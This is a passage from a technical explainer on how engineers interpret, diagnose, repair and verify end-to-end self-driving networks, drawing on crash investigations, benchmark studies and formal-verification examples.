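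The finished PARA-Drive planner works in the same way. It reads the grid and the car's own data, so the perception heads' displays can't affect the plan. An engineer can switch off every head while the car drives, and the planner then runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. If a pedestrian is missing from the display, an engineer can't tell from the display alone whether the grid lacks the pedestrian or the head failed to decode one that the planner can find.

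These results are all open-loop, a limitation that *DriveTransformer* (2025) also criticizes. Small differences in collision rate deserve particular caution. Weng and colleagues found that UniAD's original test counted collisions in 0.38 percent of cases for the human drivers' recorded paths, because it ignored the car's heading and used a coarse grid. They corrected both faults before running these comparisons.

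*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD's own evaluation was open-loop too. In later closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, UniAD completed only 16 percent of routes successfully, so labelled perception heads evidently don't guarantee good driving.

### Narrow stages and small controllers

Another approach is to limit how much information crosses the boundary. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues did this for lane keeping in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (2020). Their convolutional layers pass 32 features to a controller of 19 units and 253 connections, which computes the steering command. By comparison, PilotNet's first fully connected layer alone has 115,300 parameters. A person can plot the activity of all 19 units over a drive and look for patterns.

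Only the controller can do work that depends on the past, such as estimating how fast the car is drifting, because its units carry a state from one frame to the next while the convolutional layers process each frame separately. But the convolutional layers can still compute the right steering for the current frame and send it through one of the 32 features, as the first layer of the direct five-pixel network did. Making the controller small may even encourage this, since the convolutional layers have more capacity for the work.

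*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) interprets such compact controllers by fitting decision trees that relate a unit's activity to known quantities such as the car's offset and heading. A tree might show that a unit is active when the car is left of centre and pointing left. This is easier to read than a list of weights, but, like a linear probe, it cannot distinguish that unit from one that holds only the command "steer right", which would be active in the same situations.

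A narrow stage can also select places instead of features. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) combined attention over the input with a limit on how much information could pass, so the planner had to concentrate on a few parts of the scene, such as particular vehicles. They reported that the bottleneck slightly improved accuracy, whereas ordinary attention reduced it. The network's input was a drawn overhead view with the road users already marked, so a separate system had already done the perception. Like a saliency map, the bottleneck shows which vehicles the planner uses but not what their features represent.

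### Frozen perception and frozen planners

Freezing a backbone or blocking the gradient at the boundary stops the driving error from changing the perception layers during training, but the planner can still use anything in those layers' features, including accidental patterns that no label describes.

A designer can freeze the planner instead. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, cites DriveAdapter as a study of the coupling between perception and planning. DriveAdapter freezes a planner that learned to drive in a simulator from exact scene information, and trains adapters to compensate for the errors of a perception network that works from sensors. The simulator defined what the planner's input means before the planner was connected to the perception network.

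On Bench2Drive, DriveAdapter has a closed-loop driving score of 64.2 out of 100, compared with 45.8 for UniAD. The comparison is unfair because DriveAdapter also uses a laser scanner (LiDAR) and was trained using an expert's internal features, but it shows that a frozen planner can drive at least as well as a jointly trained one.

Other evidence favours joint learning. *UniTeD* (2026) compares a unified perception and planning network with a version that keeps the two separate. The unified network scored 2.8 points higher on PDMS, a 100-point driving score from the NAVSIM benchmark. *UniTeD* attributes the gain to removing an information bottleneck and reducing the build-up of errors. A manufacturer might accept a loss of 2.8 points to be able to test each part by itself, but training the parts separately allows this only if the numbers passed between them have a defined meaning.

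### Whether the trajectory follows the words

Many VLAs write a sentence or more before they plan. Unlike the numbers in a query, a sentence such as "Slow down for the pedestrian" has a meaning that anyone can check. The sentence is useful as an interface only if the trajectory depends on its content. In most of these models, image information also reaches the planner by other routes, so the text could describe the driving without affecting it.

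*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tests this by editing a model's own text and keeping the images the same. Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so the researchers also had another language model paraphrase each text without changing its meaning. If D is the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit is

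Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
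| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to having their text removed than to a change in the decision it states. For ORION, reversing the decision has no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning, but the researchers call the effect weak because it is 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That standard is harsh because changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move a path by a metre or two at most, so the average change of 0.64 metres could be a large part of the correct response.

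The same study compared the direction given in each model's text with the side on which its trajectory ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, no better than chance. This test may underestimate Alpamayo's consistency, because its text often describes small sideways moves. If the road bends left, a car that moves slightly right to pass a parked truck still ends up to the left of where it started. Measuring sideways movement relative to the lane would remove this problem.

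Agreement between words and path also doesn't show that one causes the other. AutoVLA's path usually matches its text, yet rewriting the text has little effect on the path, so both probably follow from the same images. *VLADriveBench*, from Uber, found a starker case in ORION, whose text and actions agreed more often than Alpamayo's. Inserting a text that had accompanied braking shortened ORION's planned path in 81.9 percent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words of that text had almost the same effect, at 81.4 percent and 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres.

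Alpamayo-1.5 behaved quite differently. On an empty road, a text about a stopped car shortened its two-second planned path by 0.39 metres, and a text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. In a closed-loop test, repeating the false text about a stopped car left the vehicle 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

A planner that follows its text can also be misled by false text. The Uber researchers told Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear when a pedestrian stood near the kerb, and it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When the pedestrian stood in the centre, it hit them in three of four. Without the false text, it stopped every time. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane, which suggests that strong visual evidence can override the text. These tests used the CARLA simulator, whose images differ from Alpamayo's training data. This may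 have weakened the model's vision, so the text might have less influence on a real road.

### Making the stated decision binding

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, tried to turn the model's words into a real interface. A language model chooses one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target value, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule reads a decision back from any three-second trajectory:

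- stop, if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second
- slow or accelerate, if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second
- keep, in all other cases.

For example, a plan that goes from 8 to 6.5 metres per second counts as slowing, but one that goes from 8 to 7.5 counts as keeping speed. A person can therefore check what the decision means without looking inside the network.

The decision reaches the planner through a small learned table and an encoding of the target value and current speed. None of the language model's internal activations pass through this channel. A planner could still ignore the decision, because in recordings the scene alone usually determines what the expert did. The researchers therefore created alternatives for each scene by keeping the expert's path and changing the speed along it. They dropped alternatives that led to a collision or broke a traffic rule,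 and trained the planner to produce the right trajectory for each remaining decision. Because the same images now have several target trajectories, the planner has to use the decision to tell them apart.

On recorded validation frames, Commit2Drive's trajectory contradicted its stated decision 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent for MindDrive, the model it builds on. MindDrive's high figure is partly due to the strict line between keeping speed and changing it. In closed loop, when the researchers compared only whether the stated decision and the trajectory involved some form of yielding, MindDrive's contradictions fell from 83.5 to 19.8 percent. The researchers also tested the link more directly by forcing a different decision. Commit2Drive's trajectory followed the new decision at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive.

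The alternative trajectories mattered most. Without them, contradictions in Commit2Drive rose from 2 to 25 percent, and the closed-loop driving score fell from 76.5 to 73.6. The interface doesn't seem to have reduced performance. After further training with reinforcement learning, Commit2Drive scored 78.5, compared with 78.0 in MindDrive's published results and 73.2 when Zhang and colleagues ran MindDrive.

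They also had hand-written rules replace the language model in some situations. When a rule for red lights or imminent collisions applied, it issued the decision, and the planner carried it out without retraining. The rules didn't improve the driving score, which went from 53.1 to 51.6 on ten routes. But the planner still worked with the replacement, which an engineer couldn't expect after replacing PilotNet's convolutional layers without retraining the rest of the network.

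The boundary has two large gaps: the planner also keeps its own internal activations, which contain information from the images, and the stated decision covers only speed. A tester can check that "stop" produces a plan to stop, but not which description of the lane determined the steering. Training produces the agreement between the decision and the plan, and nothing enforces it during a drive.

Even when the plan matches the stated decision, the car's motion may not. Over the ten routes, the motion differed from the stated decision on 52.4 percent of frames, while the plan differed from it on only 1.8 percent. The car makes a new plan before it has finished the last one, so it can output a decision to stop and a matching plan in one frame, then replace both in the next.

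### Scoring vision, language and action separately

If the stages have readable questions and answers, a tester can score each stage. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test of this kind built at the Chinese car maker Li Auto, contains 16,185 questions about 2,610 driving scenes. For each action, it includes the questions about vision and language that the action should depend on. For example, to decide whether to stop, a model should detect a traffic light and then work out whether it applies to its own lane.

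Hao and colleagues tested 12 general vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. The models chose the right action 90.7 percent of the time when the prompt included answers to the earlier vision and language questions. Accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points without the vision answers, by 4.1 without the language answers, and by 8.0 without either. The models still had the camera images in every case, although the researchers describe these tests as removing vision or language input. The results therefore show how much the supplied answers help, but not how much the models depend on the images.

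On traffic lights, GPT-4.1 had the best score on the vision questions, at 67.2 percent, but scored only 61.4 percent on the actions. GPT-4o mini scored 58.0 percent on vision and 88.0 percent on actions. A model can evidently choose the right action without answering the perception question correctly, perhaps because other cars or the navigation instruction indicate what to do. Good scores for each stage therefore don't prove that a model uses one stage to reach the next as intended. Commit2Drive's forced decisions test that link better, because they change one stage so that the effect on the next can be measured.

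### Reading the backbone at every layer

Some designers have done the opposite and connected the two parts at as many places as possible. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this to speed up control by a slow model, LMDrive, which takes in camera and LiDAR data and has a language model with 7 billion parameters. LMDrive is too slow to run at each of the simulator's 20 steps per second, so it runs at every second step and repeats its last command in between.

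The new system keeps this backbone frozen and updates it only five times a second. A smaller action module, with 337 million parameters, runs at every step. Both have 32 layers. At each layer, the action module attends to the keys and values that the backbone has stored for that layer, together with its own:

Attention(*Q*_action, [*K*_backbone; *K*_action], [*V*_backbone; *V*_action])

The backbone never reads anything from the action module, so influence runs in only one direction.

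The new system's action module has access to far more data than ORION's planner, which gets one list of 4,096 numbers from its language model. For each token, each layer of the new system's backbone stores 4,096 numbers as keys and 4,096 as values, or 262,144 over all 32 layers. Each frame adds four tokens, so 40 frames of history come to about 42 million numbers. Because the action module can take some information from layer 5 and some from layer 30, no layer has to contain a finished plan or a finished description of the scene.

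The current frame also bypasses the backbone and goes directly to the action module, along with the car's speed, a target point and the module's own previous plan. During training, the researchers randomly withheld the most recent frames from the stored history, so that the module learned to make up for out-of-date information.

On 32 simulated routes, average route completion rose from 37 percent with LMDrive to 94 percent with the new action module. Running the module only at every second step gave 82 percent, so most of the gain came from the module itself and the rest from running it at every step. But collisions with vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre, and the overall driving score rose only from 28.8 to 32.9.

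An engineer could retrain or replace the action module without touching the backbone. Replacing the backbone would be much harder, because the action module was trained to use one particular set of activations at 32 depths. It would also be harder to trace those collisions to a cause. The module could have misinterpreted the current frame, relied on old information from the backbone, or detected the other car and planned badly, and there is no single list of numbers to inspect to find out which. Two-part systems such as DriveVLM avoid this problem by passing only a trajectory from the slow part to the fast part, but the fast part then can't use any other information from the slow part.

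### What the developers argue

The companies that build these systems disagree about how much structure to keep. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a mixed design in December 2025. Learned features pass between the parts of its system, and the training signal flows back through all of them. The system also produces a structured description of the objects and road elements in the scene. Waymo argues that this description lets it check plans during a drive, measure errors more precisely and run large simulations without generating every pixel.

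PARA-Drive shows the main weakness of this argument. If learned features also reach the planner, a correct object list doesn't prove that the planner used it. Waymo can fairly reply that checking a trajectory against a list of objects doesn't require knowing how the planner chose the trajectory. But the check is reliable only if the list is accurate, and an error in features shared by the list and the plan can make both wrong.

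Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. In one of his examples, some birds on the road are about to cross and others are content to stay where they are, and a driver responds to the difference. A jointly trained network can pass on such distinctions without a designer having to name them all in advance, which would be difficult. Wayve, a British developer, also favours a single learned system over hand-designed interfaces.

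The experiments with boxes, queries and the robot arm support Elluswamy because readable summaries lost information that the planner needed. However, an interface can carry more than boxes, and Commit2Drive added a defined decision without driving worse. Tesla responds to the loss of readability by saying that its network can still produce readable outputs, such as a 3D view of the surroundings or an explanation in words. But ORION's shuffled text shows that such an output may have little to do with the reasons for the plan, so the connection needs to be tested.

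Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, prefers to combine separate systems that use different sensors and methods, so that one can catch another's mistakes. NVIDIA has also moved in this direction. In January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that runs the end-to-end Alpamayo model beside a conventional modular system. A separate evaluator decides whether Alpamayo can handle the situation safely, and if not, the simpler modular system drives.

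Because nobody can take the learned network apart, this approach puts the boundary around all of it. Only a trajectory crosses that boundary, and engineers can test the trajectory without knowing anything about the layers. The hard part is then the evaluator, which has to recognize when the learned plan is wrong and may need to perceive what the network missed to do so. The benefit of a second system depends on how rarely both fail in the same scene.

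## Tracing a driving error to its cause

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was modular and logged the results of each step, so investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could trace the error through the system.

### What the Tempe log contained

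| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
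| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognizes an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

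Uber deliberately added the last delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the human operator take over. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Until about a second before impact, the operator had been looking down towards where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show.

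The investigators could therefore identify specific design faults, and Uber could correct them. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software from September 2018 recognized a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. The new version differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show which correction mattered most.

### The same inquiry without named outputs

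If a network like PilotNet had been driving, the record would contain images and either steering commands or, in the later version, a series of trajectories. Investigators could see when the planned path stopped running through the woman, but not whether the network had missed her, taken her for a stationary object or expected her to stop. The table's columns for classification and predicted path would be empty. Investigators could recompute every activation from the saved images and the network's weights, but they would have no definition of what each activation represents.

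Motzkus and Bernhard describe debugging in such systems as repeated rounds of collecting data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

A current US investigation shows how ambiguous an account of a failure can be. In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an engineering analysis of 3.2 million Teslas with the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD), a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The agency is concerned that FSD may fail to detect when glare or dust impairs the cameras, or may warn the driver too late. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the agency had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal, and was checking six more. In many of the crashes it reviewed, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

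Losing track of a car and never detecting it are different faults. If FSD lost track of a car, it had been able to detect it and perhaps needed a better memory. If it never detected the car, the glare may have removed it from the image, or the network may have failed to pick it out. NHTSA may well have data that separate these cases, but the published wording doesn't distinguish them.

Finding the relevant crashes is also difficult. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency as saying that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented uniform identification of crashes with the system switched on, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the incidents.

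In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. A car that breaks a traffic rule may have missed a sign, or it may have detected the sign and driven on anyway, and you can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

### A procedure for an end-to-end network

An engineer who has the network, its inputs and a simulator can narrow down the cause by combining the tests from earlier sections.

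1. Reproduce the failure. Feed the recorded images, ego state and route command to the same version of the network, and check that it gives the same trajectory. If the planner starts from random noise, repeat the run with many seeds and count the failures. Also check that the control program followed the trajectory, because otherwise the fault may lie outside the network.
2. Vary the input. Remove the object from the images, move it, or change the lighting, one change at a time. Change the ego state separately. A change that prevents the failure shows what the failure depends on.
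3. Probe for the object at every layer and in every frame before the failure, using probes fitted on other drives. Look for its position, speed and future path as well as its presence. Run the same probes on drives in which the network avoided a similar object, to find out what a successful drive looks like.
4. Correct the representation. If a probe reads the wrong position, shift the activations until it reads the right one, or patch in those for a similar object from a successful drive.
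5. Run the remaining layers and see whether the plan changes. Compare the change with the effect of random alterations of the same size. If the new plan avoids the object, continue the drive in simulation with the correction in place, since one better plan may not prevent the crash.

The results point towards one of four diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | What the probes find | What happens after a correction |
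|---|---|---|
| The object is not represented | Nothing at any layer, although the same probes find similar objects on other drives | Adding the object to the activations makes the plan avoid it |
| It is represented too late | The object, but only when too little time is left to avoid it | Adding it earlier prevents the crash |
| It is represented but not used | The object, in good time | Strengthening or removing it leaves the plan unchanged, as does removing it from the image |
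| It is used wrongly | The object, in good time and in the right place | Strengthening or moving it changes the plan, but in the wrong direction or by too little |

### Where the table fails

A poor probe may fail to find a pedestrian that the network does represent, and a probe that succeeds may have detected other cars braking for the pedestrian instead of the pedestrian. If altering some activations leaves the plan unchanged, that is also only weak evidence that the network ignores an object, because information about the object may have bypassed those activations.

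The diagnosis can also depend on which quantity the engineer probes. In the Tempe crash, the software had information that something was there 5.6 seconds before impact, which would suggest that it used the information wrongly. But the information that the object would be in the car's path was not fully available until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would suggest that it came too late. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave out that the software kept changing its classification of the object.

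Several different corrections may also fix the same error. Suppose a planner multiplies the probability that a pedestrian will step out by a penalty of 50, and brakes if the result exceeds 10. With a probability of 0.1, the result is 5 and the car drives on. Raising the probability to 0.3, raising the penalty to 150 or lowering the threshold to 4 would each make it brake, so a correction that works doesn't show which value was wrong. An engineer needs other evidence for that, such as how often pedestrians step out in similar scenes. A network without named quantities may have no such value to check.

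### How late is too late

For a car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a*, the stopping time and distance are

*t* = *v*/*a*  and  *d* = *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 3.3 seconds and 33 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover those 33 metres in 1.7 seconds, so it must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before the expected impact. Any delay in planning or in the brakes makes this deadline earlier.

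Jeon and colleagues found that the signal for another vehicle became concentrated near the car only in the last second before a collision. If a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking at 6 m/s² when it is 20 metres from a stationary obstacle, it can't stop in time and hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. Braking still removes 60 percent of the car's kinetic energy, so even a late signal can make a crash less severe.

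A car doesn't always have to stop to avoid a collision, though. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. The formula therefore gives a first estimate of the deadline, which an engineer should check by adding the missing signal at different times in simulation.

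### Crashes in which the planner detected the other car

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) tried to locate the cause of many crashes at once. It tested two camera-based planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in the NeuroNCAP simulator. The other car counted as detected if its recall in the planner's own detections was at least 0.5 at distances of 5 to 35 metres. By this measure, DiffusionDrive had detected the car in 95.9 percent of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8 percent. Raising the recall threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered DiffusionDrive's figure only from 97.8 to 89.3 percent.

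The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is planning. But DiffusionDrive also detected the car in about 92 percent of the runs without a collision, so detection hardly distinguishes crashes from safe drives. It crashed in about 17 percent of the runs where it missed the car, compared with 30 percent of the runs where it detected the car. Most of the missed cars were stationary, and it avoided them anyway. The test doesn't measure whether the planner had information about the other car's speed or future path, or had it early enough. So a complete failure to detect the car didn't cause the 95.9 percent of crashes in which DiffusionDrive detected it, but those crashes could include cases of all three other diagnoses.

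In the same study, the researchers tested the planning layers more directly by copying them and training a small adapter to feed the copy the true positions of cars and lanes instead of camera features. If the copy still plans a collision, better perception probably wouldn't have prevented it. However, the test isn't reliable enough to diagnose a single crash. On ordinary recordings, only 60 to 67 percent of the collisions the copy predicted matched collisions planned by the real network, and the copy missed a little under half of the real network's collisions.

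Other tools analyze driving errors without this kind of test. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model video from six cameras and the planned path, and has it judge whether the foreground, background or weather caused the collision. The answer may help an engineer choose new training data. But the model has no access to the planner's internal computation, so it can't tell whether the planner failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one but didn't respond. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) measures how image regions influence three planners and uses this to predict trajectory errors and collisions. These predictions could help engineers choose which drives to examine, but they don't identify the cause of an error.

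### Choosing a repair

The diagnosis should determine which layers an engineer retrains. If the activations entering the last layers contain no information about an object, retraining those layers can't recover it, so the earlier layers need training too, or the car needs a better sensor. If the activations represent the object but it has too little influence on the plan, retraining the last layers may be enough. Retraining needs suitable data in either case.

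Seyam and colleagues froze perception and trained only layers in the planning head, using 50 new scenes mixed with ordinary driving. To make the scenes, they searched for attacks, which are movements of another car that would make a particular planner crash. They discarded the 15 percent of attacks that left no safe escape, computed an escape path for each of the others as the training target, and generated camera video. The table compares the resulting closed-loop collision rates with those from training on other kinds of scenes.

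| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The car recovers from its own drift | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Cars that pass close without a collision | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks designed for the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks designed for the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The frozen perception layers must therefore have held enough information to avoid roughly half of the collisions. This is better evidence of a planning fault than the detection counts are. It doesn't prove that the repair had to be made in planning, since the researchers didn't try retraining the perception layers or the whole network.

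The size of the improvement also depended on which network's scenes were used. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points with its own scenes but only 6.7 with SparseDrive's. Part of the advantage over scripted scenes comes from the escape paths. When the researchers used their own escape paths as targets in the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3 to 30.8 percent. All the attacks involved a single vehicle, so the study doesn't show whether the method would help with pedestrians or cyclists.

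Retraining the whole network can repair more kinds of fault, but it changes the activations at every layer. Probes and sparse features fitted to the old version may no longer work, and the engineer has to repeat the earlier tests. Switching off features is quicker and needs no retraining, but it removes them from every scene, including scenes where they help. The three-feature repair by Motzkus and Bernhard, for example, improved the overall score but reduced progress.

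### Why a local repair changes other scenes

Training a network on one scene affects how it drives in others because it uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose the last layer computes braking as ŷ = *w* · *z*, where *z* holds two activations and *w* holds their weights. The first activation is 1 when something is on the road, and the second is 1 when that thing looks like a person. A pedestrian on the road sets both to 1, so with weights of 0 and 2 the car brakes at 2 m/s² when it should brake at 6 m/s².

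The gradient of the squared error with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight's activation. Both activations are 1, so training raises both weights by the same amount, to 2 and 4. The car now brakes at 6 m/s² for the pedestrian, but it also brakes at 2 m/s² for a plastic bag with activations (1, 0), which it ignored before the repair.

In general, if training changes the output for scene 1 by δ in this way, the output for scene 2 changes by

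δ · (*z*₁ · *z*₂) / ‖*z*₁‖²

The change is largest where scene 2's activations point strongly in the same direction as scene 1's, and it is zero only if the two are at right angles.

Weights of 0 and 6 would have corrected the braking for the pedestrian without affecting the bag. Training on the pedestrian scene alone doesn't favour those weights, but adding scenes with bags does. For the same reason, Seyam and colleagues mixed their new scenes with ordinary driving. On nuScenes recordings, SparseDrive's average error rose from 0.609 to 0.668 metres and DiffusionDrive's from 0.574 to 0.580, while their collision rates hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because a planner can score well on these recordings without using its cameras. A closed-loop test on ordinary roads, with a count of needless braking, would be a better check.

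### Judging a repair from recordings

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop results, which are scores on recordings, with closed-loop driving scores from Bench2Drive. The comparison uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

The reported correlation between trajectory error and driving score across seven planners is −0.36, with a *p*-value of 0.43, so the relationship could easily be due to chance. Recalculating the correlation from the seven published pairs of results gives −0.14. Leaving out the planner with the largest error changes this to +0.37, which would mean that less accurate planners drive better. Seven planners are evidently too few to establish any relationship, and trajectory error is no basis for choosing between them.

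NAVSIM's PDMS, which also accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Its collision component alone reached 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little room to rank them. Bench2Drive also penalizes slow driving, so its driving score doesn't measure safety alone.

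Such disagreements have several causes besides the drift and the penalties for reasonable alternatives described earlier. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that other road users in open-loop tests typically don't respond to the car, and that closed-loop results also depend on the control program and the simulator.

Comparing versions of a single network may be safer than comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a power law as researchers scaled up data and computing power within one family of networks. The relationship did not hold across different designs.

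An open-loop test can also favour the wrong repair to a single planner. Seyam and colleagues scored each repaired version of DiffusionDrive on Challenger, an open-loop test with generated video of dangerous manoeuvres. Training on scenes where cars pass close by gave the best result of any repair, reducing the collision rate from 1.67 to 0.63 percent, but the closed-loop collision rate rose slightly, from 37.5 to 38.8 percent. Training on scenes designed to make DiffusionDrive crash reduced the open-loop rate only to 1.02 percent, but it almost halved collisions in closed loop.

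## Verifying a network that acts on camera images

A repaired planner can pass every test and still fail in a scene that nobody tried. Formal verification is meant to cover those scenes too, by computing a guarantee that holds for every input in a mathematically defined set. For a car, the guarantee should be about lanes and pedestrians. But PilotNet's input is a list of 39,600 numbers, and nobody knows how to define mathematically which such lists show a pedestrian.

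When perception and control are separate programs, engineers can get around part of this problem with an argument about errors.

### From a perception error to a position in the lane

Suppose a perception program estimates the car's offset *e* from the lane centre and its heading θ relative to the lane. A separate controller then applies the lane-keeping rule used earlier to explain probes:

1/*r* = −*k*₁*ê* − *k*₂θ̂

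The hats mark estimates. Let ε₁ be the largest possible error in the offset and ε₂ the largest possible error in the heading. The command error *d*, the difference from the command that perfect estimates would give, can't exceed *k*₁ε₁ + *k*₂ε₂.

On a straight lane and at small angles, each metre of driving changes the offset by θ and the heading by 1/*r*. Writing *e*′ for the change in offset per metre and *e*″ for the change in *e*′ per metre gives

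*e*″ = −*k*₁*e* − *k*₂*e*′ + *d*

A damped spring pushed by a force *d* obeys the same equation. If *k*₂² is at least 4*k*₁, the damping prevents overshoot, and a car that starts in the middle of the lane, pointing straight ahead, always satisfies

|*e*| ≤ (*k*₁ε₁ + *k*₂ε₂) / *k*₁ = ε₁ + (*k*₂/*k*₁)ε₂

Let *k*₁ be 0.01 and *k*₂ be 0.2, with *e* in metres and θ in radians. If the estimates are never wrong by more than 0.2 metres and 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees), the car stays within 0.2 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.4 metres of the centre. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) used a simulated car 2.164 metres wide in lanes 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side when the car is centred. That car would stay in its lane with these errors.

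The proof covers only the step from the errors to the lane position. Engineers still have to measure the errors on labelled images, and no collection of images is complete. But a single image with an error of 0.3 metres would disprove the assumption. A new perception program with errors of up to 0.3 metres wouldn't require a new proof, because the same formula gives 0.5 metres, which still fits.

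### Nowhere to state the error

PilotNet produces no estimate of offset or heading, so "perception error below 0.2 metres" doesn't refer to anything in it. A probe could estimate them, but the later layers may not use the information the probe reads, so limiting the probe's error wouldn't limit the steering error.

For lane keeping, an engineer can skip perception and try to limit *d* directly, because the true offset and heading determine what the command should be. This approach doesn't work at a busy junction, where no formula gives the correct command. Even for lane keeping, a proof has to cover every image the camera could produce at a given offset, which requires a description of those images.

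Verification researchers often start from one image and let every pixel change by a small amount. Ghalan and colleagues object that if the permitted change is large enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one, it also allows images that no camera could form. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that allowing every possible pixel value always produces counterexamples that experts reject as irrelevant, such as images without any texture.

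### Proving something about the last layers

Cheng and colleagues avoided pixels by starting the proof at a cut near the output. They worked on a network from the car maker Audi that takes in camera images and outputs the next waypoint and the direction the car should face there. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each activation at the cut.
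2. Train a small classifier on the same activations to recognise a condition, such as a road that bends to the right.
3. State an output that must never occur under that condition, such as steering far to the left.
4. Use a solver to search for activations within the recorded ranges that make the classifier answer "bends right" and the network steer far left. If none exist, the property holds for the whole range.
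5. While the car drives, check that the activations stay within the recorded ranges, and raise a warning if they don't.

A network with two activations at the cut shows how the search for a bound works. Suppose *a*₁ was always between 0 and 1 in the recordings, *a*₂ was between 0.2 and 0.6, and the last layer computes

1/*r* = 0.02*a*₁ − 0.03*a*₂

The output is largest when *a*₁ is largest and *a*₂ is smallest, which gives 0.02 − 0.006 = 0.014. It is smallest when *a*₁ = 0 and *a*₂ = 0.6, which gives −0.018. The command therefore lies in [−0.018, 0.014], and its upper end is a right turn with a radius of 71 metres.

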